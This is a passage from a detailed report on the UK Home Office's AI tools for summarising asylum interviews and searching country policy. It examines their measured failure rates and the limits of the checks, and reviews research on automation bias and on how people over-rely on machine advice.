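of cases. At a fault rate of 9%, that comes to about 18%, so the tool helps. At 22% it comes to nearly 23%, and officials would do better without it. The break-even point is a fault rate of about 14%. Nobody has measured the real values for ACS, and without them its fault rate alone can't show whether the tool does more good than harm.

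Such a trial would need about 290 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed facts from 20% to 30%, and somewhat more if each official decided several cases. For comparison, the ACS pilot logged 334 cases from officials using the tool. The main difficulty is that officials who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, so a low error rate in the trial would be less informative than a high one.

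### Checks since the rollout

Most of what is public about ACS in live use comes from Open Rights Group's six-month investigation. Two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, asked ministers eleven written questions, and Open Rights Group combined the answers with two ministerial letters and six Home Office replies to freedom of information requests. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the fullest breakdown of the sampling results and quotes the Home Office's account of how it marks the summaries.

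Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 live summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45, leaving 19 that neither passed nor failed. Summaries that fail or that someone flags go to a second review. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries again and failed 30 of them.

The marking form has five criteria, but a summary fails only if the specialist judges it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or below for consistency with the facts in the interview. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail a summary.

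This could easily matter for Yusuf. "The claimant fears reprisals after refusing to pay irrigation fees" agrees with the transcript and gives the official some idea of the case. A specialist could give it a poor mark for relevance and still pass it, or might notice that it leaves out the rifles and fail it as no use for orientation. The 22% failure rate is therefore not a count of summaries that left out something important.

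### What 203 checks can establish

The failure rate is 45 out of 203, or 22%. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit this result. With $\hat p=45/203$, $n=203$ and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\approx 0.227\pm 0.057,$$

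or roughly 17% to 28%. If the specialists instead favoured long or difficult interviews, the rate across all summaries could be lower, and if they favoured simple ones it could be higher.

Counting only the summaries that failed the second review gives 30 out of 203, or 15%, with an interval of about 11% to 20%. The Electronic Immigration Network's news report *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* shows that the campaigners quote both rates. The lower rate is the better estimate if the second reviewers were correcting the first reviewers' mistakes. If they were applying a different test, it isn't clear which rate to prefer.

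Open Rights Group calls both rates "significantly higher" than the 9% in the pilot, while acknowledging that the procedure for failing a summary is unclear. The comparison is weaker than that wording suggests, because the checks differed. In the pilot, specialists read every summary and removed any they judged inaccurate or incomplete. In live use, they check a sample and apply the two grounds on the marking form. The live rule looks more lenient on omissions, which would make the higher failure rate more worrying, but the specialists may also have become stricter about other faults. The live summaries also come from the whole country instead of two units, and the prompt may have changed since the pilot. The figures therefore don't show that ACS got worse. Specialists still reject a substantial share of the summaries they check, however, and officials now receive summaries that nobody has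 screened.

Open Rights Group also criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of summaries. That percentage assumes 70,000 cases in four months, an estimate Illingworth derives from the average number of cases the Home Office handles each month. The estimate is probably too high as a count of summaries, because Tuckett reports that the whole queue for an initial decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025. The percentage also matters less than the number of summaries the specialists check, which mainly determines how precise the results are. A random sample of 203 is almost as precise for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000.

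The sample is far too small, however, to show how well ACS works for minority groups. If a nationality makes up 2% of cases, about four of the 203 summaries would concern it. One failure among those four would be consistent with a true failure rate of anywhere from about 5% to 70%. ACS could do badly with, say, transcripts full of unfamiliar place names, and the overall failure rate would barely change. To measure the failure rate for a nationality that size as precisely as the overall rate, specialists would need to check about 200 of its summaries, either by selecting them deliberately or by checking about 10,000 summaries at random. The pilot doesn't settle the question either. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it had too few cases to test other groups properly.

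Two other sources provide little information on errors in live use. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Given a failure rate of 22%, so few reports suggest that officials rarely notice faults or rarely report them. Claimants might notice more. Yusuf, for example, would see at once that the night visit was missing if he were shown the summary. But Norris confirmed that the Home Office gives claimants no details of the tools behind a decision. In a legal opinion covered by EIN, barristers consider this practice likely to be unlawful.

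There is no published failure rate for APS in live use. In April 2026, ministers said specialists were still testing it with the Home Office's country researchers. According to EIN, Norris's successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed by August that this testing was over.

### What the borders inspector found

Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, covered AI briefly in the asylum casework inspection report published in June 2026. Inspectors did their fieldwork before ACS went live, so their findings mostly concern APS. They described the use of AI as "in its infancy" and said APS varied in effectiveness and reliability. Some staff didn't know about APS. Managers blamed this on a clash with the rollout of Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant.

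The Home Office does not permit Copilot in asylum interviews or decisions, but inspectors found evidence that officials had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these instances. If an official pastes a transcript into ChatGPT, no Home Office specialist will sample the resulting summary, so the live figures for ACS can't cover this kind of use.

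In the inspectorate's survey, which closed in August 2025, 252 decision-makers answered questions about AI. Of these, 142 had used no AI tool for interviews or decisions, 95 had used APS, 6 had used ACS and 38 (15%) ticked "other AI tools". Some ticked more than one option. The 15% is high given that the Home Office bars even Copilot for this work, but the published results don't identify the other tools.

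Of the 138 respondents who rated accuracy, 72 agreed that the tools they had used were accurate and relevant, 21 disagreed and 45 were neutral. Fifty-five agreed that the tools had improved productivity and 38 disagreed. At least 28 of those who rated accuracy had said they used no AI tool, so some answers must reflect the tools' reputation more than experience. The questions also did not separate the approved tools from the others.

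The inspection provides more evidence on the quality of decisions in general, and any judgement on the tools has to start with that evidence. From November 2024 to October 2025, Home Office staff checked 3,040 routinely sampled decisions. They scored 54% as satisfactory and 40% as unsatisfactory but probably correct in outcome. The remaining 6% received the lowest score, for decisions that were probably wrong or contained a serious error on a matter such as safeguarding or modern slavery. These scores can't be compared directly with the 22% failure rate for summaries, because the quality of a summary alone doesn't determine whether an official's decision is sound.

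The satisfactory share had risen from 45% in the year to March 2024. Most of the rise came before every official had access to APS, so it is weak evidence that the tool improved decisions. The scores are also too unreliable to reveal a modest effect, such as an AI tool raising or lowering the share by five percentage points. The Home Office calculated 62% for the same twelve months in which the inspectors found 54%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. In further checks meant to test the technical specialists' own work, senior caseworkers rated only 38% of decisions satisfactory.

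A better summary also cannot make up for a poor interview. Home Office staff rated only 64% of sampled interviews satisfactory, and inspectors found cases in which the interviewer had asked applicants to keep their answers short. If Yusuf's interviewer never asks who sits on the water committee, the answer will be missing from the transcript and from any summary of it.

### Minutes saved and the duty to read everything

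Ministers defend ACS with two claims that are in tension. Norris told Parliament in March 2026 that it saved 23 minutes per transcript, and a month later that officials must read all the evidence. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes are time spent reviewing the transcript, and concludes that ACS saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead of the record.

That argument is strong but not quite conclusive. The Home Office says that ACS speeds up "(re)familiarisation", and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. An official who interviewed Yusuf three weeks ago may save time without missing anything if she reads a half-page summary to remind herself and then goes to the passages she needs. If an official who wasn't at the interview takes over the case, any time she saves on the transcript is much more likely to come from cutting short her only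 reading of it. The Home Office published one average covering both situations.

The Home Office could settle the point fairly easily by recording whether officials open the transcript, for how long, and whether they conducted the interview themselves. It already logs every question they put to APS. Ministers instead cite, as a safeguard, a quality check of whether the official considered all the documents submitted in support of the claim. According to Illingworth, Turley confirmed that this check does not cover the ACS summary.

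The 37 minutes saved with APS are easier to accept. Much of the work it replaces is searching a long document for the right paragraph, and an official who finds it faster can still read it properly. But she may miss something she would have noticed while searching, such as the warning about armed groups two pages before the section on irrigation.

It is unclear whether the time savings have sped up the asylum system as a whole. According to EIN's account of Open Rights Group figures, the Home Office has made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. These figures don't show that the tools slow staff down, because the queue had shrunk, leaving fewer cases to decide, and staff turnover is high. The government's case that the tools have helped is just as weak. An undated answer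 published by UK Parliament lists both tools among the efficiencies behind "record levels of initial decisions", but at least part of that record is due to the more than 800 decision-makers whom Tuckett reports the Home Office recruited in 2023.

### The position at the end of 2026

Both tools were still in use in late October 2026, and the Home Office had published no evaluation of either one outside the pilots. The original evaluation had recommended a full evaluation after deployment. Norris said in April that the department's analysts planned further work on ACS, but named no independent audits when asked about them in the same question. The Home Office has since explained that the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration", but this reason for waiting is weakened by the fact that it had already given them to every asylum caseworker.

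Outsiders can't easily evaluate the tools. The Home Office refused a request for more information about the evaluation of the pilots, and the UK's information regulator, the ICO, upheld the refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (8 June 2026). It accepted that the material concerned the formulation of government policy and information that others had provided in confidence. In another ministerial answer, *Asylum*, Tapp (2026) would not commit the department to publishing its data protection assessments, and Open Rights Group has since obtained them only in redacted form. Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms, though the Home Office says it is completing the entries.

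Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and to ask the borders inspectorate (ICIBI), which Tuckett leads, to examine them. As of October, no independent body had inspected either tool. In 2026–27, ICIBI plans to inspect how the Home Office reviews refusals before an appeal and how well the immigration system learns lessons. Either inspection could find decisions that went wrong because of a summary, if the case file shows what the summary said.

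In the same undated answer, the government says it will also build on these tools when it reviews whether people with refugee status still need protection. An official doing such a review has to ask what has changed in the country since the original decision, so Yusuf could lose protection he had already been granted if the answer comes from a CPIN written before the commander took over the water committee.

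## Why people defer to an automated answer, and what reduces it

Officials in the ACS pilot said that the summaries had not influenced them, but people are bad at noticing this kind of influence. Psychologists have studied deference to machines since the 1990s, first in aircraft pilots and later in doctors and the general public. They have found it in experts, in people working in pairs, and even in people who underestimate the machine.

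### The flight-simulator experiments

The research began in aviation, where computers were taking over much of a pilot's monitoring. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research programme with Kathleen Mosier and NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, whereas the map and gauges were always right.

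The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of students followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 instead of 84. An evaluator who looked only at the totals would have approved the aid without learning that people missed 40% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% when they worked alone.

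Professional pilots make the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots had just been reminded that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all of them shut down an engine. This was partly sensible, since ignoring a real fire is usually worse than shutting down a healthy engine. But for an official whose tool makes Yusuf's claim look weak, a wrongful refusal is the worse mistake.

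Researchers long treated automation bias as separate from complacency, their term for poor monitoring of an automated system. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a single model that explains both largely by how people direct their attention. They found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. On this account, an official can make an omission error without any false belief about the tool, because she is attending to the parts of her job that the tool doesn't help with.

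### How deference arises

People monitor a process less closely when a machine is also monitoring it, even if they have a low opinion of the machine. In Skitka's study, students estimated that the automated aid announced about 81% of events, but it actually announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to give the benefit of the doubt, from reliance, a willingness or intent to depend on the system. An official could say in a survey that she isn't fully confident in the case summaries and still depend on them instead of finishing the transcript.

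Experience reduces deference to automated answers but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the system's rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong ratings compared with reading unaided, because they also include the help from correct ones.

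Skitka considered two explanations for commission errors. People may never look at the other evidence, or they may give it less weight than the machine's instruction. The difference matters for an official whose summary calls Yusuf's claim an irrigation dispute. If she hasn't opened the transcript, a prompt to open it might be enough. If she has already read about the men with rifles and decided they were part of a quarrel over fees, a prompt won't help. Reading the summary first makes her more likely to decide this, because people tend to stay too close to the first figure or account they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

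Ordinary practice provides some evidence against this worry. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a 2026 trial of a chatbot that prepared information about patients for specialists. A classifier could barely tell whether a doctor's note came from a consultation with or without the chatbot, and the notes did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. If the doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's account, some difference should have appeared. However, if a few faulty reports had each misled a doctor, the overall pattern would hardly have changed.

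Readers may also mistake fluent writing for accurate writing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The closest evidence comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer raised the share of people who agreed with it from 78% to 83%. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. An explanation also adds content, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fluent writing.

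Participants noticed contradictions and agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). Tidy summaries are therefore a concern, because they can remove details that don't fit. Rifles are an odd detail in a dispute over irrigation fees, and if a language model's summary makes them seem ordinary, the official loses a clue that might have made them suspicious.

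Workload strengthens all of these tendencies, because checking is usually the easiest task to drop. The joystick task in Skitka's experiment required constant attention, and the aid did not make the work feel lighter.

### The same pattern with language models

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people on puzzles, many with an obvious but wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, correct chatbot answers raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with working alone, and incorrect ones lowered it by 15. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when they got the answer wrong. People followed the chatbot's right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers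 coined ‘cognitive surrender’*.

These figures also explain why people keep using such tools. A correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points and a faulty one lowered it by 15, so the chatbot would have improved average accuracy unless it was wrong more than about 62% of the time. When the second experiment added time pressure, a correct chatbot made up for some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, and a faulty one still made them less accurate.

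Doctors also defer to automated answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, while the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

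The errors affected only half the cases, so the loss on each faulty case was probably nearer 28 points. Participants could choose whether to use the tool, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm of wrong advice compared with correct advice, not compared with working alone.

### What a check costs

An official who skips a check may be responding quite sensibly to her own incentives. Suppose 5% of a tool's answers are wrong and a check takes 10 minutes. She has to check 20 answers, on average, to find one error, which takes

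$$\frac{10}{0.05}=200\text{ minutes}.$$

That is nearly half a working day, assuming every check catches the error. If a check catches only 80% of errors, the figure rises to 250 minutes. Time spent checking lowers the official's productivity figures. If she misses an error, it harms the applicant, and the official may never hear about it.

Let $p$ be the share of wrong answers, $c$ the chance that a check catches an error, $H$ the harm of missing one and $t$ the time a check takes, with harm measured in minutes of work. A check is worth making when

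$$p\,c\,H>t.$$

With $p=0.05$, $c=0.8$ and $t=10$, the harm $H$ from a missed error has to exceed 250 minutes to justify the check. Suppose that only one in ten missed errors comes back to the official, and that each one that does takes her two hours to redo. Her own expected loss from a missed error is then 12 minutes, far too little to justify the check. If $H$ included what happens to Yusuf after a wrongful refusal, the check would clearly be worthwhile. A reminder to be careful changes neither the time the check takes nor the official's expected loss, which may be one reason reminders often do so little.

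When a tool is more accurate, checking its answers finds fewer errors. If each check takes 10 minutes and 1% of answers are wrong, finding one error takes an average of 1,000 minutes, even if checkers never miss one. People may then stop checking, and more errors can get through than before. Suppose officials check all 1,000 answers from a tool that is wrong 5% of the time and catch 80% of the errors, so 10 get through. If a better tool is wrong only 2% of the time but nobody checks it, 20 get through. Skipping the checks saves 167 hours, which could do some good elsewhere but doesn't help the 20 applicants affected by the errors.

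Omissions take far longer to find because the official has to read the whole source. Officials in the pilot took about 72 minutes per transcript without ACS. At that rate, if 5% of summaries left out a decisive fact, finding one omission would take about 24 hours of reading on average. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, which is what one would expect from these figures.

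### Measuring reliance

Researchers usually measure reliance in two steps. A person answers a question alone, then sees the machine's advice and answers again. The cases in which the person and the machine disagree give two proportions:

$$\text{resistance}=\frac{\text{wrong advice rejected after a right first answer}}{\text{all wrong advice after a right first answer}}$$

$$\text{acceptance}=\frac{\text{right advice adopted after a wrong first answer}}{\text{all right advice after a wrong first answer}}$$

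Low resistance means over-reliance, and low acceptance means under-reliance. Both matter, because anyone who ignores all advice has perfect resistance but no acceptance. In an invented example, two officials each disagree with a tool 100 times. Each official is right in 40 of those cases, and the tool is right in the other 60.

| | Deferential official | Sceptical official |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 40 (25%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
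| Right advice adopted | 54 of 60 (90%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Final answers that are right | 64 | 51 |

The deferential official gets more cases right, but abandons a correct answer 30 times, compared with four for the sceptic. Which official does more harm depends on the kinds of errors each makes. If most of the 30 are refusals of people who needed protection, the higher number of correct decisions does little to make up for them.

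These measures suit tools that recommend an answer, but they work poorly for tools that supply information. An official who reads the summary first has no initial answer to compare with her final one. Researchers could have her read the transcript and reach a view first, but by then she would hardly need the summary. A summary also isn't simply right or wrong. If it leaves out the night visit, the official never disagrees with it on that point or has to decide whether to follow it, so neither proportion counts the omission.

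Researchers don't need to collect a first answer if they randomly give officials sound or faulty summaries. They can also record what officials do before deciding. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found signs of over-reliance in behaviour that final results did not reveal. For ACS, such signs could include how long the official spent on the night visit and whether she went back to the transcript after reading the summary. An official who never opened the transcript has relied on the summary even if her decision is correct.

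### Making people think first

Designers can use "cognitive forcing" techniques, such as making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, or making them wait for it. In an early experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues found that these designs reduced over-reliance compared with only showing the machine's explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and staff complaints can make such designs hard to keep in a product.

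Deciding before seeing automated advice gives people only partial protection at best. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered difficult reasoning questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose this order because showing the advice with the question can artificially increase over-reliance. Among people who saw plain advice that was wrong and differed from their own answer, 56% still switched to it. Everyone decided first, so the experiment can't show how much worse the result would otherwise have been.

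The experiment compared three changes to the advice. One group saw a reminder to verify the information, another saw the model's less certain words highlighted, and a third saw reasoning that implied the answer without stating it.

| Advice | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
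| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

The second column also counts people whose first answer was wrong, since switching to another wrong answer gains nothing. Highlighting and the implied answer both made people significantly more resistant to wrong advice. They also seem to have made people less likely to follow correct advice, though those decreases were not statistically significant. If the decreases are real, they do considerable harm when the tool is usually right. With a tool that is right in 90% of disagreements, people would respond correctly 64% of the time to plain advice and 53% of the time to highlighted advice.

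Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between the two. In another task, where participants estimated how many beans were in a jar, none of the three changes clearly helped. When people were left to work out the suggested number themselves, the share who moved towards good advice at all fell from 91% to 67%, apparently because many decided the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

An official could form a rough first view without reading the whole transcript. Before opening the summary, she might read Yusuf's questionnaire and write a few lines on what the claim seems to be about. That would at least give her something to compare the summary with. None of these experiments tested this approach, and the questionnaire might mention only the water committee.

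### Links to the source

Links worked better than most of the remedies in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. When the assistant's answer came with three links to relevant web pages and no explanation, people's agreement with wrong answers fell from 78% to 68%, and their agreement with right answers rose from 67% to 73%. Adding an explanation undid most of the benefit, because agreement with wrong answers rose back to 77%.

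Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link in any of the four questions that offered them. Those who did click spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of this gap may be because more careful people are more likely to click. Even people who clicked usually gave the wrong answer in these cases, so getting people to look at the evidence solves only part of the problem.

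People describe themselves as more diligent than the click data suggest. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. This is compatible with the click data, because "some of the time" can mean rarely and the click experiment used trivia questions with no stakes. The difference is still a reason to prefer logs of what officials open over surveys of their habits.

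In an asylum tool, a good link goes to the exact passage. If it cuts a check from 10 minutes to two, finding an error at the same 5% error rate takes 40 minutes on average instead of 200, which makes checking much easier to justify. The pilot version of ACS had no such links, and links would not reveal omissions. To help with omissions, a tool could mark the parts of the transcript that its summary did not use. This would at least show the official where to look for the night visit, though the design still needs testing.

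### Warnings and displayed uncertainty

A standing warning that AI can make mistakes is the easiest remedy to apply, but the evidence for it is mixed. The reminder in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* partly succeeded, while *The Transparency Trap* (2026) concludes that disclaimers are ineffective. That conclusion deserves little weight because it rests on 52 mostly young and well-educated respondents who rated their own trust, and the study did not measure whether they had read the disclaimer. The reminder's success may also fade, because people learn to ignore a message that appears on every answer, and an official would see it every day.

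A warning that changes from case to case carries more information than one that stays the same. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 available. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light signal for each case, with a score that averaged the ratings of three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two signals.

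This is one of the more encouraging results, but it depends on the other models detecting the error. They probably can when someone has planted it in a medical case that resembles thousands of published ones. They would be much less useful for Yusuf's valley. If all three models were trained on the same kinds of national reports, they will probably agree that water committees are elected groups of farmers, and the official will see a green light.

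A signal also moves attention away from whatever it doesn't flag. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and marks 200 answers red and the rest green. The red answers include 30 of the errors. If each check takes 10 minutes, checking red answers finds an error every 67 minutes on average, three times as fast as checking at random. Finding an error among the green answers takes 400 minutes, so few officials will bother. The 20 errors there are then less likely to be found than they were without the signal. The signal may still be worthwhile if officials previously checked very little, but they should not take green to mean that somebody has verified the answer.

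### Training, feedback and a second person

Telling people how they are likely to fail reduces deference more than telling them to check. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew the simulator alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could verify the aid's instructions, a second was told that they had to, and a third was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

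Students in that third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 among those who had learned only that they must verify and 3.84 among those who had learned that they could. None of the training reduced omission errors. A person who knows about commission errors can double-check each instruction, but when the aid misses an event, there is no instruction to prompt a check.

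A prompt to "verify" beside every instruction had no effect on either kind of error. Adding a second person also had no effect, even though both members of each pair knew they were responsible for monitoring. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, as a senior caseworker has other files to review. A second official who reads the same summary is a weak safeguard for the same reason, and she may assume that her colleague has read the transcript.

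The doctors in Pakistan had far more training than Skitka's students, and planted errors still lowered their scores. Every doctor in that trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

People seem to defer less after seeing actual failures than after getting general advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the participants earned a small bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had got it right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that they rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. Either the bonus or the feedback could explain the improvement, because the same participants received both. Even they accepted most of the wrong answers.

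Asylum officials get almost no feedback of this kind. An appeal may reveal a wrongful refusal months later, when the official has moved on to other cases or another job, and the judgment may not mention the summary. Training could provide this feedback by using closed cases in which a summary left something out. Trainees would decide each case from the summary, then read the transcript and find out what they had missed. Skitka's results suggest that such training should concentrate on omissions, since merely describing them did not help.

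### Accountability for how the work is done

Early experiments give only qualified support to the idea that making people answer for their decisions reduces over-reliance on automation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put professional pilots through simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect. However, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation made fewer errors, regardless of what the experimenters had told them.

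*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that, among both students and commercial pilots, those who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This doesn't prove that feeling accountable caused the checking, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. If so, a new reporting duty would add paperwork but lead to little extra checking.

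If accountability does reduce deference, these studies suggest holding officials accountable for how they reach a decision. If a manager reviews only whether Yusuf's refusal was correct, the official has a reason to write a defensible letter, which she can do from the summary. She has a reason to read the transcript if the manager will ask which pages she read and why she accepted the summary's description of the dispute.

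## What experiments with officials and judges show

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students, pilots, doctors or members of the public. Officials and judges might behave differently, because they know the work and may have to explain a decision to a supervisor or a higher court. In studies, they have shown less blind deference than the laboratory results would suggest. Some also ignored advice that might have helped, and some followed advice more readily when it concerned certain groups.

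### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias and for selective adherence, which means following advice when it matches a stereotype. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 members of the public were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

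The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the advice came from a person or a machine made no significant difference.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants. They did not favour the algorithm either, and they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal may explain the result, but the civil servants could also have guessed what the study was about, or their training could have made the difference. If the scandal is the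 reason, the effect could fade as new staff replace those who remember it.

The experiments measured automation bias by comparing trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert, so a participant who accepted every prediction from either source would show no bias. This comparison can miss over-reliance, as when an official adopts a wrong country summary without checking it but would have accepted a colleague's memo just as readily.

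Selective adherence can produce unequal decisions even if the software treats everyone alike. Suppose a tool flags 20% of claims from each of two nationalities as doubtful, and officials act on 80% of the flags for one nationality and 50% for the other. They then act against 16% of the first group and 10% of the second, a gap that an audit of the software alone would miss.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites two studies of American judges. In Kentucky, Alex Albright found that the racial gap in incarceration grew after judges began receiving risk scores for bail decisions. Judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. The other study examined judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors.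 They tended to follow mistakenly light recommendations for violent offences and to discount mistakenly heavy ones, which protected defendants from some of the errors.

### Call screeners who received wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives the best field evidence on how officials respond to wrong outputs. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that displays a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without investigating.

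The tool miscalculated some of its inputs, often by reading a family's history as zero, so some of the scores on screen were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and analysed decisions on 11,802 reports. They left out reports the county was legally required to investigate, because workers had no choice about those.

The workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after it was introduced, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory. Many of the tool's errors did not seem to mislead them. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed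 score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra investigations look well chosen.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated overscored reports about as often as correctly scored ones. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports it labelled mandatory. Some of those investigations were probably justified, since a report can be serious even when the model rates the family as low risk.

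The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They had heard the call themselves and could open the county's database, which still held the correct family history. Someone who decided mainly from those sources would respond to the real risk whatever the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. Many of the errors were also small, and they were not randomly assigned.

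An official who personally interviewed Yusuf is in a similar position to the call screeners. She heard about the men with rifles, so she may notice if a summary omits them. She is much less able to check country information. She has never been to the valley, and if the search tool returns four accurate sentences about elected committees, she has no second source that would make her doubt them.

### Bail scores in Wisconsin and Utah

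Researchers have also run randomised trials in working courts. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received a risk score in some bail hearings but not others. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to estimate whether an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or release without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

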